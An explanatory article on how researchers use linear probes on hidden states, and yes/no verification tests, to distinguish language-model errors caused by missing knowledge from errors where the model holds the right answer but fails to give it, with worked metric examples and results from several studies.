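# Using internal probes to tell whether a language model that answered wrongly lacks the knowledge or fails to express it

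## Two kinds of wrong answer and how a probe reads hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When it answers a question wrongly, it may never have learned the fact in training, or it may have learned the fact but failed to express it. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by recording the numbers the network computes while it processes a question and a proposed answer. They then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the answer is right.

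In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's open model Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 sampled answers. The model may not have learned who makes the bus because its training text contained too little about it. Or it may have learned this, but a stronger association with BMW's engine keeps it from giving the right answer. Marking the answer wrong doesn't show which explanation is correct.

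A benchmark that counts right answers also cannot distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to express it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can say where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but cannot name the band that played its first gig there. Missing facts call for a larger model or more training data, while facts the model has but fails to express call for changes to later training or for letting the model reason before it answers. A developer who misdiagnoses the problem either trains the model on facts it already has or keeps rewording prompts for facts it lacks.

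The question matters in practice because large models seem to lack a fact less often than they fail to recall one they have stored. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could reproduce 95 to 98 percent of the facts when the prompt contained the original passage leading up to them. Without intermediate reasoning, the same models failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. Developers probably prioritise Wikipedia in training data, so the share of missing facts could be much higher for obscure material.

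A **knowledge-absent failure** is a wrong answer from a model that neither stores nor computes the right one. A **knowledge-suppressed failure** is a wrong answer from a model that does store or compute the right one, whatever the cause. "Suppressed" means that the answer is lost between the model's internal states and its output, not that the model intends to hide it. The definitions include computing because some questions, such as whether a conclusion follows from some premises, have no stored answer to look up. The line between the two kinds of failure is not always sharp, since a model can hold a fact weakly and spread its probability over several answers.

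### How an answer gets lost

In the Volvo and Oasis cases, the model seems to have stored the fact but failed to recall it when asked. In a related failure, the model can recall each fact separately but does not use them to answer the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models had to choose between a correct candidate and a distractor. The models also answered two supporting questions, one whose answer rules out the distractor and one whose answer confirms the correct candidate. For one setting of Anthropic's Claude, the model had answered both supporting questions correctly on about 61 percent of the items where it chose wrongly.

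A biased threshold can also cause a wrong answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half were valid, and the other half each differed from a valid conclusion by one edit. The model answered YES every time, so it scored exactly 50 percent. Yet when a probe on its hidden states scored a random valid conclusion and a random invalid one, it scored the valid one higher about 96 percent of the time. The model's bias towards YES was so strong that evidence against a conclusion never changed its answer.

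Sometimes the prompt steers a model away from an answer it knows. In the same experiments, a larger model from the same family, with 4 billion parameters, had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise. Under one ordering of the options, its output scores favoured the unsupported conclusion in about 97 of 100 pairs, so the model had distinguished supported from unsupported conclusions but attached the wrong letters. Gekhman and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Turpin and others, who found that the structure of a prompt can lead a model to give wrong answers about facts it knows, with plausible justifications.

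Training can teach a model to give an answer other than the one it holds internally. Gekhman and others (2024) found that fine-tuning a model on new facts can make it answer wrongly about facts it already knew. Tuning on human preferences can also make models too agreeable, but Villuri and colleagues found that the small model answered YES to nearly everything even before any such tuning, so the tuning did not introduce that pattern. Even when a probe finds the correct answer inside a model, explaining why the model did not give it requires separate evidence.

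### From text to a score

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn by predicting the next token. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains this for non-specialists. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer revises a token's vector based on the tokens before it. The vector for one token at one layer is a **hidden state**, and in a model of any useful size it contains at least a thousand numbers.

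After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score, called a **logit**, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. If YES and NO were the only tokens, with logits of 5 and 3, YES would get a probability of 0.88. A model that always emits its top-scoring token will answer NO only if NO has the higher logit, so evidence that narrows the gap without reversing it doesn't change the answer.

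A **linear probe** is a separate and very simple classifier:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is a hidden state and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, b is a constant, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For a toy hidden state of two numbers, h = (2, −1), with w = (1, −0.5) and b = −0.5, w·h is 2.5, adding b gives 2, and the sigmoid of 2 is about 0.88. The probe's estimated probability that the answer is correct is therefore about 88 percent.

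To find w and b, researchers run question–answer pairs labeled right or wrong through the model and record a hidden state for each, usually at the last token of the answer. They then adjust w and b, leaving the language model unchanged, until right answers score high and wrong ones low. *LUMOS* (2026) takes the typical approach of fitting one such classifier per layer and keeping the layer that does best on held-out questions.

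Each logit is also a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state. A probe does the same kind of arithmetic as the model's final step, but the researcher picks the weights for one purpose and can apply them at any layer, so a probe can, in principle, find something the output misses. The choice of layer matters a great deal. In the logic experiment of Villuri and colleagues, probes on the first few layers did little better than guessing, and the signal levelled off only around layer 16. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of language models tend to get the clearest linear readings from middle layers, and that this has no settled explanation.

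Researchers usually grade a probe by its **AUC**, the chance that it scores a random true case above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The 0.9 is higher than all three false scores, and the 0.4 is higher than two of them. The true statement therefore scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.83.

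If we squeeze all five scores into the range between 0.91 and 0.99 without changing their order, a threshold of 0.5 labels all five statements true, and accuracy falls from three in five to two in five. The AUC is still 0.83. Because AUC ignores the threshold, it is the better measure when a bad threshold might be the reason for the wrong answers.

AUC can also mislead when it pools answers to many different questions. A probe can then score well by recognising which questions are hard, as *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question prevents this.

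### What the diagnosis infers from a probe

The diagnosis depends on one inference, that the model holds the right answer if a score computed from its hidden states is higher for that answer than for plausible wrong ones. In the Volvo case, the probe gave 0.465 to "Volvo Buses" and 0.080 to "Volvo", both of which count as correct. "BMW" got 0.024, and every other wrong candidate also scored below "Volvo". By this inference, the failure was knowledge-suppressed, meaning that the model held the right answer but didn't express it.

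The preference has to hold across the candidates. A low score for "BMW" alone would show little because, as Gekhman and colleagues note, one can know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. A single question is also weak evidence, since a random ordering of the six candidates would put the two correct ones on top one time in fifteen. The comparison therefore has to be repeated over many questions.

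A probe may score well because it memorised its labelled training examples or learned the task from them, not because the model has the knowledge. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can fit only by memorising, and measure how far its performance drops. The performance of linear probes tends to drop a lot, which is the main argument for keeping probes simple. Belinkov also notes that classifiers can extract a fair amount of information from networks with random weights, so a score above chance is weak evidence that the model has the knowledge.

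A probe's training labels can also make its comparison with the model's own answers unfair. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes were more accurate than the direct answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. But the probes had trained on many labelled examples, and the models had not. When the team fine-tuned GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs, its direct answers beat the probe on two of three datasets. This doesn't show that the probe had supplied knowledge the model lacked, since fine-tuning also helped the model, but it does make "the probe beat the output" a weaker finding than it sounds. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against the most obvious form of this problem by keeping the test facts out of the probe's training set. Subtler forms need the control conditions described in "Ruling out a probe that works out the answer itself or reads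 something other than truth".

The other weak point is that a probe may read information the model doesn't use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with that task because it never varied. Yet a probe read tense from one such network with 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 82.4 percent for a network trained on an equal amount of mixed-tense data and 50 percent for guessing. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a feature has formed in the hidden states from the claim that later computation uses it. Only an intervention that changes the hidden state and checks whether the output changes to match can support the claim about use.

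This affects the diagnostic label less than it might seem. In a knowledge-suppressed failure, the right answer by definition did not reach the output, so some lack of use is expected. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports an example: on trials that a model had answered wrongly, a probe on the last layer still picked out the correct value 74 percent of the time, with chance at about 2 percent. The problem matters more for choosing a remedy, because a better prompt may not help if the model has no working route from the readable information to its answers.

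A failed probe is much weaker evidence that information is absent than a successful probe is that it is present, so one failed probe isn't enough to conclude that a model lacks the knowledge. It shows only that this kind of classifier found nothing at the layers tested. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) notes that a network can pack many features into overlapping directions, so a linear probe can fail to find information that is there. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an ongoing dispute over whether simple probes should be the default, since a simple probe can miss information that a more complex one would extract.

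### Where the idea came from, and who can use it

Researchers trained classifiers on the internals of neural networks before chat models existed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version to study what each layer contributes, and language researchers used similar classifiers to look for grammar. Work on truth followed in 2022 and 2023. Kadavath and others showed that models can estimate the chance that their own answers are correct. Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on internal activations to detect false statements, and Marks and Tegmark mapped how true and false statements separate in hidden states. Burns and others found such a separation without labels, using contrast-consistent search.

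Some of this early work used the language of lying. Liu and colleagues open their paper with a model whose output favours "yes" when asked whether Sting is a police officer, while a probe on its hidden states favours "no". They looked for cases where the two confidently disagreed and the probe was right, and found a significant number in only one of three datasets. More often, one or the other was unsure, and much of the probes' advantage came from better-calibrated confidence.

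All of these probes read hidden states, so a researcher needs either the model's weights or a developer willing to expose its activations. Gekhman and colleagues worked with open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Villuri and colleagues used models of up to 8 billion. Calderon and colleagues chose a purely behavioural test because they wanted to include frontier models whose weights are closed. With those models, an outside researcher can still compare answers across prompts and, where the provider returns them, look at token probabilities.

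## Asking the model to verify the answer it failed to give

When a model misses a question, an easy next test is to show it the right answer and ask whether that answer is correct. A model that never names Volvo Buses as the maker of the B58 might still answer "yes" when asked about Volvo Buses and "no" when asked about BMW. This test works on closed models, as other behavioural tests do. It requires more than a multiple-choice question does, because the model has to judge each candidate on its own instead of picking the best of several.

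Many models are better at verifying answers than at generating them, a difference called the **generation-verification gap**. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tracked this gap for individual facts, from a model's first exposure to a fact until it partly forgot the fact or learned a newer version.

### Putting numbers on the gap

Davidson and colleagues write a fact as a triplet, such as Paris, is-capital-of, France. The generation utility, U_G, is the probability that the model gives the right answer to the open question, averaged over many facts. The verification utility, U_V, also depends on how often the person asking proposes a wrong answer. If α is the share of wrong proposals, then

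U_V = (1 − α) · P(accept a true statement) + α · P(reject a false statement)

A model that always says yes accepts every true statement and rejects no false one, so it scores 1 − α without knowing anything. A model that always says no scores α. The corrected utility subtracts whichever of these is higher:

U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

For basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 gave the exact final score half the time, so U_G was 0.50. It accepted 80 percent of true scores and rejected 88 percent of false ones. If half the proposed scores are wrong, U_V is 0.84. Always saying yes would score 0.50, so the corrected utility is 0.34. The raw gap, U_V − U_G, is also 0.34, by coincidence. If only one proposal in ten is wrong, U_V is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.88, or about 0.81. Always saying yes would then score 0.90, so the corrected utility is −0.09. A diagnosis should therefore use equal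 numbers of true and false statements, so that always saying yes or always saying no scores only 0.50.

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about one of these games and Alice is right. If the model's two verdicts are independent, it accepts her score and rejects his 70 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.88). It accepts only Bob's score 2.4 percent of the time, accepts both about 10 percent of the time and rejects both 18 percent of the time. The verdicts may not be independent for the same game, but the estimate still gives a sense of how well a model can judge an answer that it produces only half the time.

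### Why judging can be easier than producing

In exams, people find it easier to recognise a name on a list than to recall it, and cognitive scientists have long treated recall and recognition as related but partly separate processes. For a language model, the two tasks also differ because a verdict is a choice between two tokens, such as True and False, while an answer is a sequence in which every token has to be right. If the model gives the right token a probability of 0.8 at each of four steps, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.41. Davidson and colleagues suggest this as a plausible cause of the factual gap but did not test it separately.

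A factual gap between checking and answering differs from a computational one, where checking a solution takes less work than finding it. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave models 288 small sudoku puzzles. The largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, solved about 9 percent of them, and keeping only the solutions it approved raised its accuracy by 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing, so checking also requires some skill. *UQ* (2025) reports that on hard questions the ability to check answers grows faster than the ability to produce them, although the trend is noisy. A model may also prefer better prose than it can write, but this aesthetic gap is of little use for diagnosing errors because there is no objectively right answer.

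A model can check a proposed solution to a computational task without having solved the task itself. Correctly judging a finished sudoku grid, for example, doesn't show that the model had worked out the solution when it failed to give it. Correctly judging a factual answer is better evidence of stored knowledge, because there is usually nothing to work out.

A theorem shows how far judging and producing can come apart. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied a way of scoring answers that uses only the probabilities a language model gives them. It compares a trained model, π, with the starting model, π_ref, and scores an answer y to a prompt x by how much the training raised its probability:

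r(x, y) = β · (ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x))

Here β is a positive constant. The score is a verifier with margin δ if every correct answer scores at least δ above every incorrect one. The theorem is that r can be such a verifier even when

π(correct | x) ≤ π_ref(correct | x) · e^(δ/β)

where π(correct | x) is the total probability of all correct answers. To see how this can happen, multiply the starting probability of every correct answer by e^(δ/β), leave the wrong answers alone, and rescale everything to sum to one. Rescaling shifts all the scores by the same amount, so every correct answer ends up exactly δ above every wrong one. With δ/β = 2, the factor is about 7.4. If the starting model had one chance in a million of answering correctly, the new model has at most about seven in a million, yet its scores separate right from wrong perfectly.

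The theorem assumes that every answer is either correct or incorrect, and computing the score requires the starting model for comparison. It proves that such a model can exist, but not that ordinary training will find one. Razin and colleagues therefore also trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, round trips through a network that visit every point once. On new networks, it ranked a real cycle above a false one 99.3 percent of the time but never generated a correct cycle. The task was computational, and the verdicts came from the score above, not from asking the model. Still, a model that judges an answer reliably may be unable to produce it under any prompt.

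### How the gap opens during training

Real facts make it hard to study where the gap comes from, because nobody knows how often they appeared in a model's training data. Davidson and colleagues instead used 150 invented facts about politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. Each fact appeared in ten paraphrased sentences. They fine-tuned eight open models on these sentences: Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2, each in a version with 3 to 4 billion parameters and another with 11 to 14 billion. The fine-tuning data contained no questions, so the models had to answer and verify using what they had learned from plain statements.

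After each pass through the data, the team asked the models to give the answers and to judge proposed ones. To limit the effect of any tendency to agree, they asked both whether each proposed answer was correct and whether it was incorrect.

Every model learned to verify answers before it learned to give them. For part of the training, verification accuracy was well above chance while generation accuracy was near zero. The gap then narrowed as both approached their ceiling, generally sooner in the larger models, but Phi-4 Mini (3.8 billion parameters) kept a gap throughout. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training sentences, could fall steadily while the gap opened, peaked and closed. A developer who watches only the loss therefore can't tell whether the model can state a fact or only recognise it.

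Training then continued on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to generate the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level, especially in larger models and in models that had trained longer on the invented facts beforehand. The loss on the original sentences rose as generation collapsed, but kept rising after verification had stabilised.

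Finally, the team took models that had learned the original facts and trained them on rewritten sentences that gave each fact a new answer. The models almost entirely stopped giving the old answers and gave the new ones, but they accepted both when asked to verify them. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state and say it arises because nothing in the new sentences contradicts the old ones. Ordinary text has the same shortcoming, since an article about a new office-holder rarely adds that earlier articles are out of date. A model that accepts an answer may therefore be recognising one that used to be right.

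The false statements in this study were fairly easy to reject because they paired an invented answer with a real subject, such as Hoibalbali as a cure for malaria. The team chose real diseases because they saw no clear truth about whether an imaginary drug cures an imaginary disease. But a model could pass this test even if it would accept any invented drug as a cure for the imaginary disease Blue Striped Axzazari. The two abilities appeared in the same order in all eight models, but it is unclear how precise the early recognition was. The same doubt applies to the models that accepted both old and new answers.

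### The same pattern in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Outsiders cannot control the training data of commercial models, so Davidson and colleagues chose facts that get different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning Mega Millions lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. They made false statements by shifting index values by up to 2 percent and game scores by one to ten points, and by changing two of the five main lottery numbers.

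The results followed the order seen with the invented facts. For the oldest and least covered events, the models could neither answer nor verify. With more coverage they could verify but not reliably answer, and for recent, well-covered events they could do both. Lottery numbers never reached that last stage. The averages over the three datasets, with the models set to low reasoning effort, were:

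| Model | Gives the right answer | Accepts true statements | Rejects false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

Coverage is only a proxy for how often a fact appeared in the training data. These facts are also numbers, and a model that has learned the approximate level of the index in a given month could reject some false values without having learned the exact close. Part of the gap may therefore arise because one test requires an exact figure, while approximate knowledge can be enough for the other.

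The team used the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly ranking of songs, to look for outdated answers. They asked the models whether a song had held a certain rank in a certain week, and sometimes substituted the song that held that rank a few weeks earlier or later. The odds of a correct rejection were about 42 percent lower for GPT 5.4 and 37 percent lower for Gemini 3 Flash with these substitutes than with random popular songs. The effect was strongest for adjacent weeks. GPT 5.4 accepted songs from earlier weeks more often than songs from later weeks, as one would expect if it retained old answers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted both about equally, which looks more like confusion between similar facts.

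### Studies that found no gap, or the reverse

Song and colleagues found that language models barely improved their accuracy on factual questions by checking their own answers. They sampled 128 answers to each of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions benchmark, using Qwen-2 models of four sizes. The same model then labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and the team kept only the answers it rated highly. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 29 percent correctly and the 72-billion one 41 percent. Filtering never raised accuracy by as much as one point at any size, and sometimes lowered it. They suspected that checking adds almost nothing because a model has either learned a trivia fact or it hasn't.

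Davidson and colleagues reply that models may have seen the facts in such a benchmark often enough for the gap to close. But the models still missed most of the questions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation unless they had learned nearly every fact either fully or not at all. The definition of the gap probably matters more. Song and colleagues measured how much a model gains by filtering its own answers, and filtering can only help if a right answer is among them. Gemma never produced the right answer to the Volvo question, so this measure would show no gap even if the model accepted "Volvo Buses" every time someone proposed it. The measure therefore misses the cases in which diagnosing suppressed knowledge would be most useful.

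Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, also had models choose among their own answers. In 54 of 56 comparisons, choosing gave no statistically significant improvement over taking an answer at random. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was 79.9 percent with random selection and 80.1 percent when it chose, while the smallest Llama 2 model's fell from 37.1 to 20.2 percent. These results give good reason to doubt that models can improve themselves simply by selecting their best answers, but they don't show whether a model would recognise a right answer it had never produced.

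West, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Generative AI Paradox* that on 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed humans at producing answers but trailed them at picking the right answer from a list. This may look like the reverse of the usual gap, but it compares models with people. A model that produced 80 percent correct answers against a human's 75, and picked the right answer 85 percent of the time against the human's 95, would fit the paradox and still be better at picking answers than producing them. Davidson and colleagues add that these datasets, which include dialogue and summarising, test something other than factual recall.

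### How bias and easy candidates inflate the gap

GPT 5.4 nano has the largest raw gap in the table above, at 0.39, because its average verification score was 0.39 and its generation score was zero. Random guessing would have scored 0.50 on verification, so the corrected utility is −0.11 and the model showed no useful ability to verify. A positive raw gap is therefore not evidence that a model knows the fact. The generation score is also misleading, because the model refused most of the open questions on less-covered subjects, and refusing to answer is not evidence that it lacks the fact.

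The usual test can also hide a bias towards yes. If researchers propose only the right answer, a model that agrees with everything appears to know every fact it missed. The small model that answered YES to every logic question is an extreme case, discussed alongside P(True) in "Checking whether the probe adds anything to the model's own output scores". More reasoning does not necessarily help. When Davidson and colleagues raised GPT 5.4 mini from low to medium reasoning effort, it accepted more true statements (91 percent, up from 71) but rejected fewer false ones (43 percent, down from 54).

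Models can also be biased towards "no". Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, converted questions about legal texts from a choice between two named options to a yes-or-no format. In English, all five models chose the answer equivalent to "no" 31 to 203 percent more often after the change. When Braun asked whether the models disagreed with a statement, so that "no" meant agreement, four of the five still leaned towards "no". German and Polish showed no consistent pattern, and the result may not extend to trivia because all the texts were legal. But a bias towards "no" would make a model reject right answers that it could otherwise tell from wrong ones. A model that accepts 30 percent of true statements and 5 percent of false ones looks ignorant when tested on true statements alone, yet its balanced score is 0.625.

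The choice of wrong candidates matters just as much. A model can reject "Banana" as the capital of France without knowing the capital. On a summarising task, West and colleagues found that GPT-4 picked the right summary every time when the alternatives were off topic, but 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong TriviaQA answers with correct answers to unrelated questions, the models became much better at choosing than at generating, even though their knowledge had not changed.

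The model's own wrong answer can serve as a hard candidate for each question it failed. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts from a similar check of whether a model accepts its own answer. For the Volvo question, accepting Volvo Buses is weak evidence that the model knows the answer if it also accepts BMW. A fair test would include BMW and several other plausible manufacturers, each in both phrasings.

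### Half-learned facts

Suppose a model fails to name the right answer but accepts it when proposed and rejects five plausible alternatives. Coin flips would get all six verdicts right one time in 64. If the model does this on many questions, it must hold some trace of those facts, but the trace may be too weak to produce the answers. A **half-learned fact** is one that a model has seen often enough in training to recognise but not to state. The invented facts passed through this stage early in training, and later training on other material returned them to a similar state. A fully learned fact produces the same pattern of verdicts when a stronger association overrides it, as "BMW" may override "Volvo Buses".

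A model that verifies the right answer therefore doesn't necessarily have suppressed knowledge that a better prompt would bring out. If it has only half-learned the fact, more exposure to that fact can close the gap between verifying the answer and giving it, as it did for most of the models in the experiment by Davidson and colleagues, while rewording the question may not help. Their results for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 suggest that many of the gaps were of this kind, because raising the reasoning effort from low to medium barely changed the share of right answers. That comparison can't rule out that some reasoning helps compared with none.

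Failing a balanced verification test is also evidence that a model lacks the fact. Recognition came first and lasted longer in the training study, so a model that can't tell the right answer from plausible wrong ones is more likely to lack the fact than one that merely fails to state it. However, a model can score the right answer higher and still fail the test. It might give "True" a probability of 0.97 for Volvo Buses and 0.90 for BMW, and so accept both. *RankAlign* (2025) preserves this difference by comparing a model's generation and verification scores across a range of candidates, without first reducing each score to yes or no.

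## Training a probe to rank the right answer above the wrong ones

A probe can score candidate answers from a model's hidden states without asking the model to judge them. But much of the early work on truth in hidden states trained probes for **error detection**, predicting whether the answer a model has just given is wrong. A successful error detector doesn't show that the model holds the right answer, since it's possible to know that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one.

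Error detectors may also work partly by detecting which questions are hard, which doesn't help to rank answers to the same question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained error detectors on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, a probe on Mistral 7B Instruct used the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, and predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUC of 0.76. A probe on the last token of the finished response reached 0.71. The hidden state at the end of the question may already contain traces of the coming answer, but a probe could also get this score by picking out questions that the model usually gets right.

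Diagnosing a wrong answer requires comparing candidate answers to the same question. Gekhman and colleagues built their study around this comparison.

### Building the candidate set

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a dataset of questions built from facts in the Wikidata database, and were of four kinds: whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. Each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. A model could name the right capital city by luck, since there are only about 200, but a spouse could be any of billions of people.

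For each question, the team took the model's most likely answer, found by choosing the top-scoring token at every step, and sampled another 1,000 answers. The samples include difficult wrong answers, such as BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58, that a random list of companies might not include.

Earlier tests were weaker because their wrong candidates were easy to spot. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) points out that an influential dataset by Azaria and Mitchell contained statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". The dataset also included false statements made by swapping in random values, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen. Servedio and colleagues instead favoured false statements that the tested model found plausible. They also left out facts whose true version the model found too surprising, since a model can't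 judge a fact it never learned. Earlier findings held up only in part, and the probes had trouble with answers the models had generated themselves.

Sampling can miss the right answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, all 1,000 samples were wrong for 56 percent of the questions. For 64 percent, the samples didn't include the reference answer as worded in Wikidata, so the team added it by hand. Without this step, the test could never detect knowledge that the model fails to produce.

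Next, Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model from another family, labelled each candidate correct or wrong by comparing it with the reference answer. Simple text matching would have found only 19 to 40 percent of the correct answers, depending on the kind of question, because it misses rewordings. The team checked 1,080 of the model's labels by hand and estimated that it found practically all correct answers. Between 91 and 100 percent of the answers it labelled correct were correct.

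### Choosing where to read and what to train on

The next step is to choose the token and layer from which to take the hidden state. For answers that consist of a single name, Gekhman and colleagues ran the question and the candidate answer through the model as if the model had just generated it, and recorded the hidden state. They trained one probe per layer and kept the layer whose probe did best on about 200 separate questions.

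Choosing which token to probe takes more care in longer responses. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the last token is several words away from the answer. Orgad and colleagues had a language model locate the tokens that make the response right or wrong, here "Hartford", and placed the probe there. For Mistral 7B Instruct, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths questions. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the AUC on TriviaQA rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. Probing the wrong token can therefore lead researchers to underestimate what a model knows.

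The choice of training examples matters at least as much. If the examples are a model's own answers to many questions, labeled right or wrong, the right answers will come mostly from questions the model has the knowledge to answer, and the wrong ones from questions it doesn't. The probe can then learn to tell these two kinds of question apart and become an error detector again. If each right answer is instead paired with an invented wrong one, the model will usually assign the invented answer a low probability, so the probe can learn to track probability instead of correctness.

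Gekhman and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by training only on questions that the model answered correctly with its top-scoring answer, which they took as a sign that it knew the fact. They used that answer as the right example. For the wrong example, they sampled 200 answers to the same question at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, and picked an incorrect one at random. Both examples then come from a question the model can probably answer, so the probe can't rely on differences between known and unknown questions. They argued for this design but did not test whether the alternatives do worse.

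The training set had 2,000 questions, 500 of each kind, and the probe performed nearly as well with half as many. No training question appeared in the test. For marriages, the team also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the other way round. Otherwise, a probe that had learned whom Alice married could have used this when tested on whom her husband married.

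### Computing K and K*

Once every candidate has a score, the researcher pairs each right answer with each wrong one and counts:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

**K\*** is 1 if K equals 1, and 0 otherwise. A tied pair counts against K. K is closely related to AUC but compares only answers to the same question. The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question, but Gekhman and colleagues used a single wording to save computing time.

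In the Volvo case, each of the six candidate answers gets four scores. Two use the probability that Gemma generates the candidate, and one of these is adjusted for length. A third, P(True), is the probability Gemma gives to "True" when asked whether the candidate is correct.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
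| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. On P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three wrong candidates and ties with "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two. P(True) therefore orders five of the eight pairs correctly, so K is 0.625. The probe orders all eight correctly, so its K and K* are both 1.

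All the probe's scores are below 0.5, so an error detector using the probe with the usual threshold would have rejected all six candidates, including both correct ones. Only the order of the scores shows that the probe favours the right answers. The ranking also depends on which candidates are included. If "Volvo" and "BMW engines" had been the only two, all four scores would have ranked them correctly, and the Volvo question would have shown no gap.

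K* is fragile. It equals 1 here because "Volvo" scored slightly higher (0.080) than "BMW Group" (0.065). If the judge had mistakenly labelled "Stellantis" correct, K would have dropped to six pairs out of nine and K* to zero. Gekhman and colleagues therefore used K as their main measure. But K can be high even when the model wouldn't choose the right answer. With one right answer and 200 wrong ones, a K of 0.95 means ten wrong answers score higher than the right one. K is useful for measuring partial knowledge across many questions, but a claim that the model holds one particular answer needs K*, or something close to it.

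Both measures should be compared with chance. A random score orders half the pairs correctly on average, so its expected K is 0.5. With one right answer and n wrong ones, a random score is equally likely to rank any of the n + 1 candidates first, so K* is 1 with probability 1/(n + 1). That is about 17 percent with five wrong answers and 0.5 percent with 200.

### The gap in three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each, spread across four question types. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher average K than any of the output-based scores, and every difference was statistically significant. The same was true of K*.

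On average, the probe's K was 40 percent higher than that of the best output-based score. This difference is relative, so a rise in K from 0.50 to 0.70 would count as 40 percent. It doesn't mean that 40 percent of the models' knowledge was hidden. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma and only 14 percent for Llama. P(True) was the best output-based score throughout, and it ranked answers especially well in Llama, which largely explains that model's small gap. The section "Checking whether the probe adds anything to the model's own output scores" covers whether a better output score could close the remaining gap.

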